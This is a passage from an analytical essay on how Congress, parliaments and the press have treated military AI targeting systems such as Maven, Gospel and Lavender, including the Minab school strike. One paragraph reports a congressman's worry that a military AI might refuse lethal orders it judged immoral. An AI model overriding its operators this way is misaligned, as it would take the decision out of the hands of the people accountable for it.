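Many of the provisions encourage the adoption of AI. The act for 2024 required the Pentagon's chief AI officer to design a pilot programme that would use AI to plan aerial refuelling. The act for 2023 required a draft policy to expand the intelligence agencies' use of AI tools that need no programming. The act for 2021 authorised grants for teaching AI, among a dozen other subjects, to high school students in the Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps.

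Other provisions require studies and reports. For example, the Coast Guard must regularly assess unmanned vessels and satellite tracking and report every two years on how they affect its missions.

In the second part of its analysis, the Emerging Technology Observatory found that very few provisions set performance requirements or made other concrete demands on AI systems, though some dealt with the appropriate use of autonomous weapons or with guidance on human oversight. About twice as many provisions addressed risks, such as unreliability, as addressed harms. More dealt with measures such as funding and consultation than with risks or harms.

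Even the provisions on risk and harm are often about threats to the armed forces or the United States, rather than what an American system might do to a civilian. The observatory's "safety" category includes provisions to ensure that military systems can operate autonomously where GPS does not work. This makes a drone safer for the forces who rely on it when an enemy jams its signal, but not for people on the ground below. "Harm to infrastructure" includes assessments of the threat from drone swarms and ways of countering them. "Security", the most common risk, includes protecting the military's own AI from attack. The number of provisions on risk and harm is therefore weak evidence of Congress's interest in people whom American software might wrongly mark as targets.

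The law firm Mintz reached a similar judgement about the act for 2025 in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). It said the act's AI provisions direct defence agencies to start pilot programmes and support adoption of AI but do not substantially regulate its use, although a bipartisan group of senators had called for comprehensive AI legislation in 2024. Mintz also called them the first AI provisions that the 2023–24 Congress had passed, which is wrong because the same Congress had passed the previous year's defence act, with its refuelling pilot programme.

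A large number of laws on military AI does not necessarily mean much scrutiny of its harms. A count gives the same weight to a classroom grant and to a ban on a weapon. It also partly reflects how easily different proposals can become law. A member who wants a study of military AI can attach it to the defence act that Congress passes every year, while a member who wants rules for hiring software usually needs a bill that can pass by itself. A reporting requirement reveals harm only if Congress asks about harm. For example, the Coast Guard's report has to cover the effect of unmanned vessels on "mission effectiveness", and it could do that fully without mentioning that one of them had hit a fishing boat.

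The provisions are still important. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025) expected the act for 2026 to affect the use of AI in war and intelligence for decades. This makes it more important to examine what members say when they question the people who use these systems.

### Four sessions in the spring of 2026

The table sorts the issues members raised at four public sessions. The roundtable entries come from press accounts and an opening statement, and those for the last session come only from the two senators' opening statements.

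| Session | Systems in use: harm | Systems in use: speed and advantage | Future systems: harm | Future systems: speed and advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Oversight, April 16 | Government data in chatbots; deepfake pornography; AI in the Iran war; energy use | Automated factories | Social unrest; "our own destruction" | Competition with China; AI that refuses to help kill |
| Senate Armed Services, April 30 | Schools hit in Iran, with no stated link to AI | None | AI making final targeting decisions, even with nuclear weapons | None |
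| House Armed Services subcommittee, May 14 | Gaps in the rules for targeting software; civilian harm | Combat value; chatbots on classified networks | Weaker rules for autonomous weapons | Doctrine and communications for drones |
| Senate Armed Services subcommittee, May 19 | None | AI in the Iran war; companies' newest models | None | The race with China |

#### The Oversight roundtable

Two House Oversight subcommittees held the April 16 roundtable, "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The stated purpose was to examine AI's importance for growth, productivity, industrial competitiveness and national defence (Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity*, 2026). Rep. Eric Burlison, who chaired one of the subcommittees, opened by speaking of the need to win a competition with China (House Oversight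 Committee, *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity*, 2026). He introduced seven guests, including executives from the tractor maker John Deere and a manufacturing start-up, a lobbyist for manufacturers and a law professor.

By contrast, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by Newsday, that the discussion "took a turn toward the existential". On a congressman's website, the same story has the headline *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, followed by a sentence about angst and fears of destruction. "Quietly" is misleading, since the event was open to the public and the organisers had announced a livestream a week earlier.

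"Existential" describes only some of the questions and worries that the article attributes to eight members. James Walkinshaw was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive data into chatbots, William Timmons asked about a ban on pornographic deepfakes, and Yassamin Ansari raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and the energy it consumes. These three members were discussing systems already in use. Dave Min feared a revolution if Congress failed to prepare for AI's effects, and Maxwell Frost imagined the house on fire in ten years. Only Eli Crane asked whether we might be "engineering our own destruction". Burlison wanted to know how districts could attract AI firms.

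The eighth member, John McGuire, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. His concern was about a hypothetical system and about war, but it was the opposite of the usual fear, that military AI might kill too much.

Many members were also worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it could apparently break into banks and government agencies. This concern is hard to classify as a present or a hypothetical risk, because people were already using the model but the damage members feared had not happened.

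A reporter chose which remarks to print, so percentages drawn from the article would be unreliable. But even though the article leads with existential fear, about as many members in it asked about present harms as about future ones. The guests were not especially apocalyptic either. Robert Atkinson, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us, though he wanted serious federal funding for safety research. ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026) gives his main argument, that if AI raised productivity growth by one percentage point a year, American output would be 22% larger by 2045. This is also a claim about the future, of the hopeful kind that Leach found in the Senate.

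#### The defence secretary's hearing

On April 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended a $1.5 trillion budget request before the Senate Armed Services Committee. Of the first 14 senators to ask questions, only Kirsten Gillibrand raised AI, according to the committee's official transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request* (2026). The others asked about subjects including the cost of the war, munitions, Ukraine, bombers and dismissed generals.

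Gillibrand told Hegseth she had not yet heard him say that he would not let AI make final targeting decisions, even when nuclear weapons were involved. She also cited press reports that 22 schools had been hit, with hundreds of deaths at a girls' school, and asked why he had made a 90% cut to the office meant to help the military avoid civilian targets. Her point about AI concerned a power it might be given. She did not mention AI when she asked about present harm, or ask whether software had helped choose any of the buildings that were hit, and nothing in the exchange shows that it had.

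Hegseth answered a few minutes later, when Senator Mike Rounds gave him more time. He said there was a human in the loop and called the suggestion that there wasn't a "classic Anthropic talking point". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. His answer rules out the possibility that no human is involved, but leaves open how carefully the human checks what the software proposes.

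Later in the hearing, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), Senator Jacky Rosen asked Hegseth to confirm what he planned to use AI for. Hegseth also said that the United States had to stay ahead, and named "targeting cycles" among the capabilities where AI provides an advantage.

The public transcript probably understates the senators' interest. The committee had held a classified session that morning, and Hegseth said Anthropic was "half of what we talked about previously", apparently referring to that session.

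#### The House subcommittee on military technology

On May 14, legislators had their best chance to ask about a deployed targeting system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that Maven Smart System, the military's main AI command software, and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) said that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and had reduced the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East, presumably a different step, from weeks to hours. He did not mention civilians in the statement.

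Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, a full transcript, shows that eleven members asked questions after receiving this information. Several wanted the Pentagon to open an innovation office in their state or praised the one already there. Others asked about secure rooms for contractors, nuclear propulsion in space, inventory spreadsheets, wildfires and drones that trail fibre-optic cable to resist jamming. Don Bacon, the chairman, asked the witnesses how they had directly improved combat capability. McGuire asked how Congress could cut red tape.

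Lawmakers also raised some other concerns. Ro Khanna questioned Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, about shares he had held in Elon Musk's company xAI while the Pentagon had a $200 million contract with it. Michael said he had recused himself. Chrissy Houlahan asked about ethical guidelines for biotechnology rather than AI.

Only the last questioner, Sara Jacobs, a guest who was not on the subcommittee, asked about harm from AI in targeting. Her exchange with the witnesses took about five of the hearing's 74 minutes. She pointed out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy requires weapons to allow appropriate human judgement, and that its extra reviews apply to individual weapon systems. Maven is used at an earlier stage, to identify and classify possible targets, and can affect who is killed even if a person makes the final decision. She asked which policy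 covered that stage.

Stanley said that many policies on lethal force applied and were older than AI. When Jacobs asked why there was no equivalent directive for AI in operational decisions, he referred her to the Pentagon's policy office and said that his office treated AI like any other technology. He said that civilian harm was not the research and engineering office's responsibility. When she pressed him on whether the office considered that risk when choosing tools, he said, "Every day." In his view, people and AI both make mistakes, and combining them produces faster and better decisions with less collateral damage.

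Stanley may be right, but he offered no error rate or comparison with earlier campaigns, and nobody had time to ask for either. At the Senate hearing two weeks earlier, Gillibrand had asked about AI that might act without a person, and Hegseth could dismiss the question by saying a person was involved. Jacobs began by accepting that a person was involved, so the same answer would not have been enough.

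#### The Senate subcommittee on new threats

The opening statements on May 19 in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026) also focused mainly on speed and advantage. Joni Ernst, the Republican chair, wanted to know whether the military was using the leading AI companies' products "to the greatest extent possible". Elissa Slotkin, the senior Democrat, compared AI to the nuclear race and estimated that China was six to twelve months behind.

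Slotkin had also proposed limits in March, when she announced a bill that would require a person to decide when and how to launch autonomous weapons and would leave nuclear decisions to the president alone. Legislators can want both to win a race and to set rules for it, and they may mention only one of these aims in an opening statement. A House hearing on the human rights effects of military AI followed in September.

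### Britain and the European Parliament

British parliamentary committees gave present harms more prominence. In August 2023, between the first and third of the Senate hearings, the House of Commons science and technology committee published an interim report on governing AI that listed twelve challenges, with bias first, privacy second and existential risk last. The order doesn't measure attention, but the list shows that a committee of MPs considered both kinds of risk at the height of public alarm about extinction.

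The House of Lords went further on military AI by setting up a special committee on AI in weapon systems, whose report, *Proceed with Caution*, appeared in December 2023. The committee judged that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". It called for human control throughout a system's life and for an international ban on AI in nuclear command. The committee spent most of a year examining military AI, with a focus on its dangers. But it dealt mainly with autonomous weapons, much as the expert debate did, and it could only make recommendations.

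The European Parliament's record is nearly the reverse of Congress's. In 2018 it called for negotiations on a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Its main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, bans some civilian practices, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and sets rules for the most capable general-purpose models. But it exempts systems used only for military purposes. The European Union does have one firm limit on military AI. Under a 2021 law, with narrow exceptions, its defence fund may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over whom they attack. That rule does not cover software that only proposes targets to an officer, and neither do the extra reviews that Jacobs asked about.

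## How AI targeting systems became a public issue

The American and Israeli armed forces used AI to find targets for months or years before most people heard of it, but in 2026 publicity came almost at once. Formal questions about harm to civilians took much longer to come, and neither country appears to have adopted a binding rule for this kind of software.

In the table, a "major report" is one that started a public argument, and a "hearing" is a formal session at which someone raised possible harm to civilians from the system. The first such hearing may have taken place earlier than the date listed, because a passing question at a budget hearing is easy to miss.

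| System | First known use | First major report | First hearing, at the latest | First binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven (US) | December 2017 | March 2018 (3 months later) | May 14, 2026 (another 8 years) | None known |
| Gospel (Israel) | May 2021 | November 30, 2023 (30 months later) | September 16, 2026 (another 33 months) | None known |
| Lavender (Israel) | October 2023 | April 3, 2024 (6 months later) | September 16, 2026 (another 29 months) | None known |
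| Maven Smart System in the Iran war (US) | February 28, 2026 | Within about a day | May 14, 2026 (another 11 weeks) | None known |

The first and last rows are about the same programme at different times. Both hearing dates refer to the session at which Sara Jacobs asked which policy covered Maven. The September hearing was in Washington, and it counts for the Israeli systems only because the organisers put an article about them in the record.

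The law of war applies whatever software an army uses, so "none known" doesn't mean that these strikes took place outside the law. But Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Hudson also reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

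Secrecy only partly explains the delays in public attention. The Pentagon announced Project Maven in 2017, months before troops used it. In May 2021 the Jerusalem Post named Gospel in an article that called that month's fighting in Gaza the first AI war. Neither disclosure caused much argument. The argument over Maven began when Google employees objected to it, and the argument over Gospel began when Israeli intelligence officers raised objections anonymously with a reporter.

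### Project Maven

American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed more footage than analysts could watch, and some of it was never viewed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this problem in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse some of the footage with computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects in images. Google was an early partner.

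In March 2018 the website Gizmodo reported Google's role in Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. The system they objected to was already in use. American forces had been using it in Iraq, Syria and Somalia since December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. So the best-known protest against military AI doesn't fit the claim that people worry only about imaginary systems. But the protesters' demands were about Google's conduct, and the project continued after Google left, with the data-analysis company Palantir taking over the work.

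The software has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which handles a target roughly as follows:

1. It gathers data. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, among them drones, satellites and radar.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one on the user's screen.
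3. An analyst checks the label.
4. The user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
5. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, became part of Maven in late 2024. Commanders can now ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system can review damage reports after a strike and produce new lists within minutes. According to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. She thinks that at that speed people are quietly losing the ability to check its output.

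The evidence that Maven is fast is much better than the evidence that it is accurate. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS infers that the software can speed up decisions without losing rigour or judgement, but such exercises provide little evidence of how often the targets would have been wrong. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% overall for human analysts (Air Force Times). The models may have improved since then. The percentages also measure object recognition, so they can't be used as a rate of wrongful strikes.

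Connecting the software to a particular death can take years. In October 2019, during the American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's own observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. NPR reported his account that December, but Maven's part in the strike became public only with Manson's book, more than six years after the raid. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, and the dispute was over who was in it. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

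Shabibi also analysed strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm to civilians. The article's headline goes further and says that harm increased when Maven arrived. Even if it did, Maven may not have been the cause. The United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased civilian harm by itself, and the number of strikes that Maven aided is still classified.

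### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender recommends people. Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, for which he interviewed anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

Gospel searches surveillance data for places that militants may be using. An analyst reviews its proposals and passes the approved ones to the air force. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

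According to Abraham, Lavender is used to find traits shared by people the army already believes to be militants, such as changing phones often or being in a chat group with a known militant. It then gives most people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on these traits. Officers decide how high a score makes someone a target. Other software signals when that person has gone home, where bombers can find him, often with his family. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

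According to Abraham's sources, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10% of cases, a rate based on a manual check of a few hundred names. If both figures are right, it wrongly marked as many as 3,700 people. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The Israeli army disputes this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, denied using AI to identify terrorists, and said that analysts examine each target independently. Both sides accept that analysts consult the system when they choose targets. They disagree mainly about whether the analysts really check its suggestions, and no published records settle the question. Nobody knows how many civilians died because of a bad recommendation.

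### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound but had been separate since at least 2016, according to Amnesty International USA's *Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) Markup* (2026).

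Within days of the deadly strike on a school in Iran, people suspected that AI had been involved. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) traces the suspicion to reports that Claude had helped in the capture of Venezuela's president and to Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon. A military logistics programmer told a local news site that the department had built a Claude-based system into many core decisions. Defense One (2026) thought this was a misleading description of one component of Maven. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how extensively the military had used AI.

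Some records already present the suspicion as fact. *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, lists the school bombing among the results of Maven's recommendations. Researchers who use such a database to count AI harms will include the allegation as an established case.

The military's preliminary findings pointed to outdated intelligence. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that investigators had examined whether AI was at fault, but officials told the paper that new technology was an unlikely cause. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had missed changes in satellite images or failed to record them. The sources thought AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school.

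Bloomberg published a fuller account in September, from American officials and people involved in the military's internal review. An American analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which still described the site as a military facility. Maven then included the site among the recommended targets for the first day. Some people at Central Command relied on Maven too much, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, according to a Chinese summary, CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose office the Pentagon had cut, never assessed the site.

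Bloomberg's sources and Albergotti's both say that people failed to update a record. Bloomberg's sources add that software passed on the outdated record and that its users assumed it would have caught the error. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Albergotti's headline went too far in clearing AI. But nobody has reported a finding that a model mistook a picture of a school for one of a barracks, or that software ordered the strike.

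CNN's reporting makes the users look worse. Its sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff trusted the software to warn them. Perhaps the warnings covered only the age of a record, and staff expected the software to detect that the building itself had changed.

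These details come from anonymous sources, because the Pentagon had still not published its findings in late October. Investigators had submitted the findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more study. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026)), and Representative Jason Crow asked again in October. Two days after Crow's letter, news came that officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026)). Members of Congress therefore held hearings and made budget decisions for most of a year without an official answer about what the software had done.

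### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suspicion fell on Claude because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, mostly over things Claude was not being used for. Anthropic's terms restricted using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When they renegotiated a 2025 contract, the Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On March 6, a week into the war, the Pentagon named the company a "supply chain risk", a label that requires military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results by the time CSIS wrote.

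Neither restriction seems to have ruled out Claude's work in Maven, where people approve the strikes and the targets are abroad. Claude was already helping officers sort targets in Iran, but someone who followed only the contract dispute might have thought the issue was whether it would one day help to kill without supervision.

Many reporters did connect the two subjects. The headline of Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* also mentions the Pentagon's fight for autonomous weapons. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* discussed the school and who is accountable when software contributes to a strike. A source close to Anthropic told the programme that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. But Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate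 and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. These accounts may differ only because some describe the model and others describe the whole platform around it.

A few articles can't show how much of the coverage concerned existing uses. Measuring that would require counting stories about the dispute and recording whether each one mentioned Maven or only the two restrictions. Still, the examples suggest that reporters began covering a deployed system because of an argument over hypothetical uses. The argument may also have drawn their attention to the wrong part of that system, since the reported failures at Minab involved an old record, two unconnected databases and an understaffed office, none of which Anthropic's restrictions had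 any bearing on.

OpenAI, SpaceX and Google have since agreed to supply their technology for use on the Pentagon's classified networks. So Google, whose employees made Maven famous by objecting to military work, may provide a replacement for Claude.

### The September hearing and the 2027 defence act

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on September 16. The commission can investigate and publicise abuses but cannot write or amend legislation. In the hearing announcement, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, co-chairs James McGovern, a Democrat, and Chris Smith, a Republican, listed decision-support systems before autonomous targeting tools. The hearing record includes Abraham's article on Lavender.

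The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. The hearing was devoted to the problem Jacobs had raised in May. But no witness represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so nobody at the hearing could be made to explain how Maven had performed. The hearing also took place three days before reports of Bloomberg's findings on Minab.

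On November 2, the day before the midterm elections and eight months after the war began, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. They were writing about current practice and presumably thought that Congress had not yet asked enough.

The committees that can change the law received proposals in June, as they prepared the defence act for 2027. In a letter dated June 2, Amnesty put AI near the end of a long list that included the war, strikes on boats, landmines and cuts to civilian protection. Amnesty blamed the Minab strike on a failure to verify the target and argued that AI increases the risk of such failures.

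A day later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and two other advocacy groups wrote to the same committees with a narrower request, that the act give people the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons. They quoted Vice President J.D. Vance, who had just told Air Force graduates that humans, not machines, must decide over life and death. They also pointed out that the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomy at any time without a vote in Congress.

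The groups presented their proposal as a limit on autonomous weapons, but it would apply to "any AI-enabled system involved in the use of lethal force", including Maven. The person who approves a target would need enough time and information for real judgement, and could not simply rubber-stamp a machine's recommendation. This would be difficult to enforce, because the log of a strike approved in 20 seconds would look the same whether the officer had thought hard or not at all.

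The matter was still unsettled in October, when the Center for American Progress urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to put limits on military AI in the act. The previous year's act became law in December.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Stewart and Hinds, and Blanchard and Bruun, say that autonomous weapons dominate the debate about military AI. If they are right, the complaint about AI news in general may also apply to that debate.

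Official rules and speeches provide some support for this. The Pentagon's directive, the European defence fund's restriction and the United Nations talks all concern autonomous weapons. Vance's principle is also easy to accept because the Pentagon can say it already complies, as Hegseth did in April. Requiring a person to decide would probably not have prevented the reported failures at Minab.

However, autonomous weapons are in use too, and not only against missiles and radars. The Lantos commission's record also contains a New York Times article from August 2026 headlined "A Drone Killed Three Ukrainians. It Was Guided Entirely by A.I." Campaigns against such weapons in 2026 are at least partly about a present harm. Where there is an imbalance in attention, it is better described as one between two types of deployed system, with the type that acts without a person getting more.

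The amount of public attention may not be fixed either. The groups that wrote to Congress in June began with concerns about autonomous weapons and proposed a rule that would cover decision support. This is only one letter, but it shows that concern about autonomous weapons can lead to proposals about decision support.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) raises a different objection that applies to both subjects. An American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another strike killed ten civilians there in 2021. Officials called the first a tragic incident and the second a tragic mistake. For Crootof, Minab is another such case, with AI as the new element. If so, moving attention from autonomous weapons to decision support would still leave out much of the problem, because the military keeps making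 preventable errors with whatever tools it has. Crootof wrote in April, before Bloomberg's sources described overreliance on Maven. But their account also includes a neglected note and absent specialists, both of which could have led to the same strike without AI.

The balance of attention also seems to have changed in 2026. Maven was in the news from the first days of the war, the September hearing featured decision support prominently, and the November questions were about targeting. Nobody has counted stories or hearings on each type of system before and after February, so the size of the change is unknown. It may last only as long as public interest in the war.

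### Systems that never became public

The table at the start of this section includes only systems that somebody exposed, announced or argued about, so it can't show how long an average targeting system takes to become a public issue. Suppose ten systems entered service in 2018, and reporters found three after one year and two after five years, while the other five are still secret. The average delay among the known systems is 2.6 years. The average for all ten is unknown, but it must be longer, because the other five have already been secret for eight years.

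Recent systems make the delays look even shorter. If an army began using a system in early 2026 and the public already knows about it, the delay can't be longer than a few months. Slow cases from the same year won't appear in such a table until 2030 or later. The apparent improvement from 30 months for Gospel to a day for Maven in Iran may therefore be partly an illusion. It also helped that reporters already knew Maven's name and that Central Command's commander praised its AI tools in a video briefing on March 11.

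It is also hard to judge from the known cases how much harm AI targeting does. After American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, researchers asked whether AI had assisted the strike that led to one man's death. A military spokesperson said they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning, according to Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. If the armed forces don't record which strikes used AI, no one can compare those strikes with others, which makes it hard to check claims that the software saves civilians or kills them.

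Finally, the cases come from two countries where employees can protest, officers talk to reporters and publishers print books about secret programmes. The table has no row for Russia or China, but we can't infer from that whether they use such software or whom it has harmed.

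## How journalists choose what to cover

Secrecy keeps some AI systems out of the news. When reporters know about a system or a warning, they still have to decide whether it is a story, and researchers have proposed three well-known accounts of how they decide. All three predate the current interest in AI, and they can predict opposite results for military AI. Studies of AI coverage also point to a simpler influence. Companies supply a steady stream of announcements and people willing to talk about them.

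### News values, indexing and the issue-attention cycle

News values are the qualities that make an event seem worth reporting. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge drew up the classic list in 1965, after studying how Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Researchers have revised it many times, but most versions include conflict, novelty, magnitude and famous people. Sam Altman's warning of extinction in May 2023 had nearly all of these. A wrongful arrest after a faulty face match has conflict and a sympathetic victim, but it directly affects one person, and by the tenth case an editor may see nothing new in it. Galtung and Ruge also thought that events that unfold between one edition and the next are more likely to become news. By that reasoning, a speech is more likely to be covered than a gradual decline in how carefully officers check lists of targets.

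The political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed the indexing account in 1990, using the New York Times's coverage of American funding for rebels in Nicaragua as a case study. According to Bennett, journalists match the range of views they report to the range among officials. If leading politicians disagree about a policy, reporters quote both sides and make room for outside critics. If the politicians agree, the critics get little space, however good their arguments.

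The economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle in 1972, with pollution as a main example. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public and makes people eager to solve it. Their interest fades once they realise what solving it would require, though it usually stays higher than it was before the event. Downs thought this cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority, benefits other people and is no longer exciting. Biased hiring software fits that description well, but extinction doesn't because it would hurt everyone.

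| Account | Warnings about future AI | AI already in use in war |
|---|---|---|
| News values | Heavy coverage, especially of famous people's warnings | Heavy coverage when people die |
| Indexing | More criticism when officials disagree | Little criticism until officials disagree |
| Issue-attention cycle | A peak, then a decline | A peak after a strike or scandal, then a decline |

The British headlines of 2023 look like the alarmed stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, and the blander headlines of 2024 and 2025 look like the stage when public interest declines. But AI companies keep restarting the cycle by releasing new models. Each new model tends to produce similar stories on different news sites, according to SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*.

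### Deaths without documents

War involves conflict and deaths, so news values predict that AI targeting should be among the most heavily covered uses of AI. Indexing predicts little criticism of it, because most members of Congress who discuss military AI want more of it. Secrecy should also limit criticism, since the officials who hold the documents decide which ones reporters see. The amount of coverage alone can't test these accounts, because heavy coverage can be attributed to the deaths and light coverage to the secrecy. Testing them requires looking at what prompted the coverage.

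Google employees started the argument over Project Maven, and anonymous intelligence officers started the one over Gospel. Politicians started neither, which counts against a strict version of indexing. The Minab school strike fits indexing better, because the Pentagon was already quarrelling with Anthropic and Democrats in Congress soon demanded answers. But the strike also killed many children, so news values would predict the same attention.

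The strike in Syria in which Barakat lost his arm helps separate the effects of news values and secrecy, because NPR reported it years before Maven's role became public. The deaths were enough to get the strike covered, but reporters could not learn from them that software had detected the vehicle. News values may therefore explain which strikes become stories, while secrecy determines whether those stories mention AI. This is only one case, but it suggests that someone could read a lot of war coverage and learn very little about military AI.

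### Whom reporters quote

The best-known count of sources in AI coverage dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. The Reuters Institute, a centre for research on journalism at Oxford, found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry also supplied 33% of the individual sources, almost twice the share from universities, according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

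*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) provides a newer and more careful count. It covers one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, from November 2020 to November 2022, so its articles too predate ChatGPT, by about two weeks. Eleven trained coders found 1,588 articles that interpreted AI, for example as an economic opportunity or a moral problem, and recorded who offered each interpretation. The researchers then repeated the analysis with software.

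| Speaker | Share in hand coding | Share in automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The columns differ so much because the software counted named people and organisations that were the subjects of sentences, whether or not they offered a view of AI. For example, it counted a minister who opened a laboratory as a political voice. It also missed most journalists, who rarely name themselves in their own articles. The hand coding is the better guide to who gets to interpret AI for the public.

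Among interpretations that did not come from journalists, about 36% came from business, 31% from scientists and 9% from politicians. The business figure is close to the Reuters Institute's 33%, although that is a share of sources rather than interpretations. Soldiers and judges, whom Zai and colleagues grouped together, had only a marginal share.

Bennett's indexing account, in which officials set the range of opinion in news coverage, is hard to apply to AI because officials so seldom speak in the coverage. Zai and colleagues describe the AI debate as largely event-driven, meaning that no election or parliamentary timetable organises it, and they think this gives journalists more say. Bennett's account may still apply to defence policy, which is closer to the case he studied.

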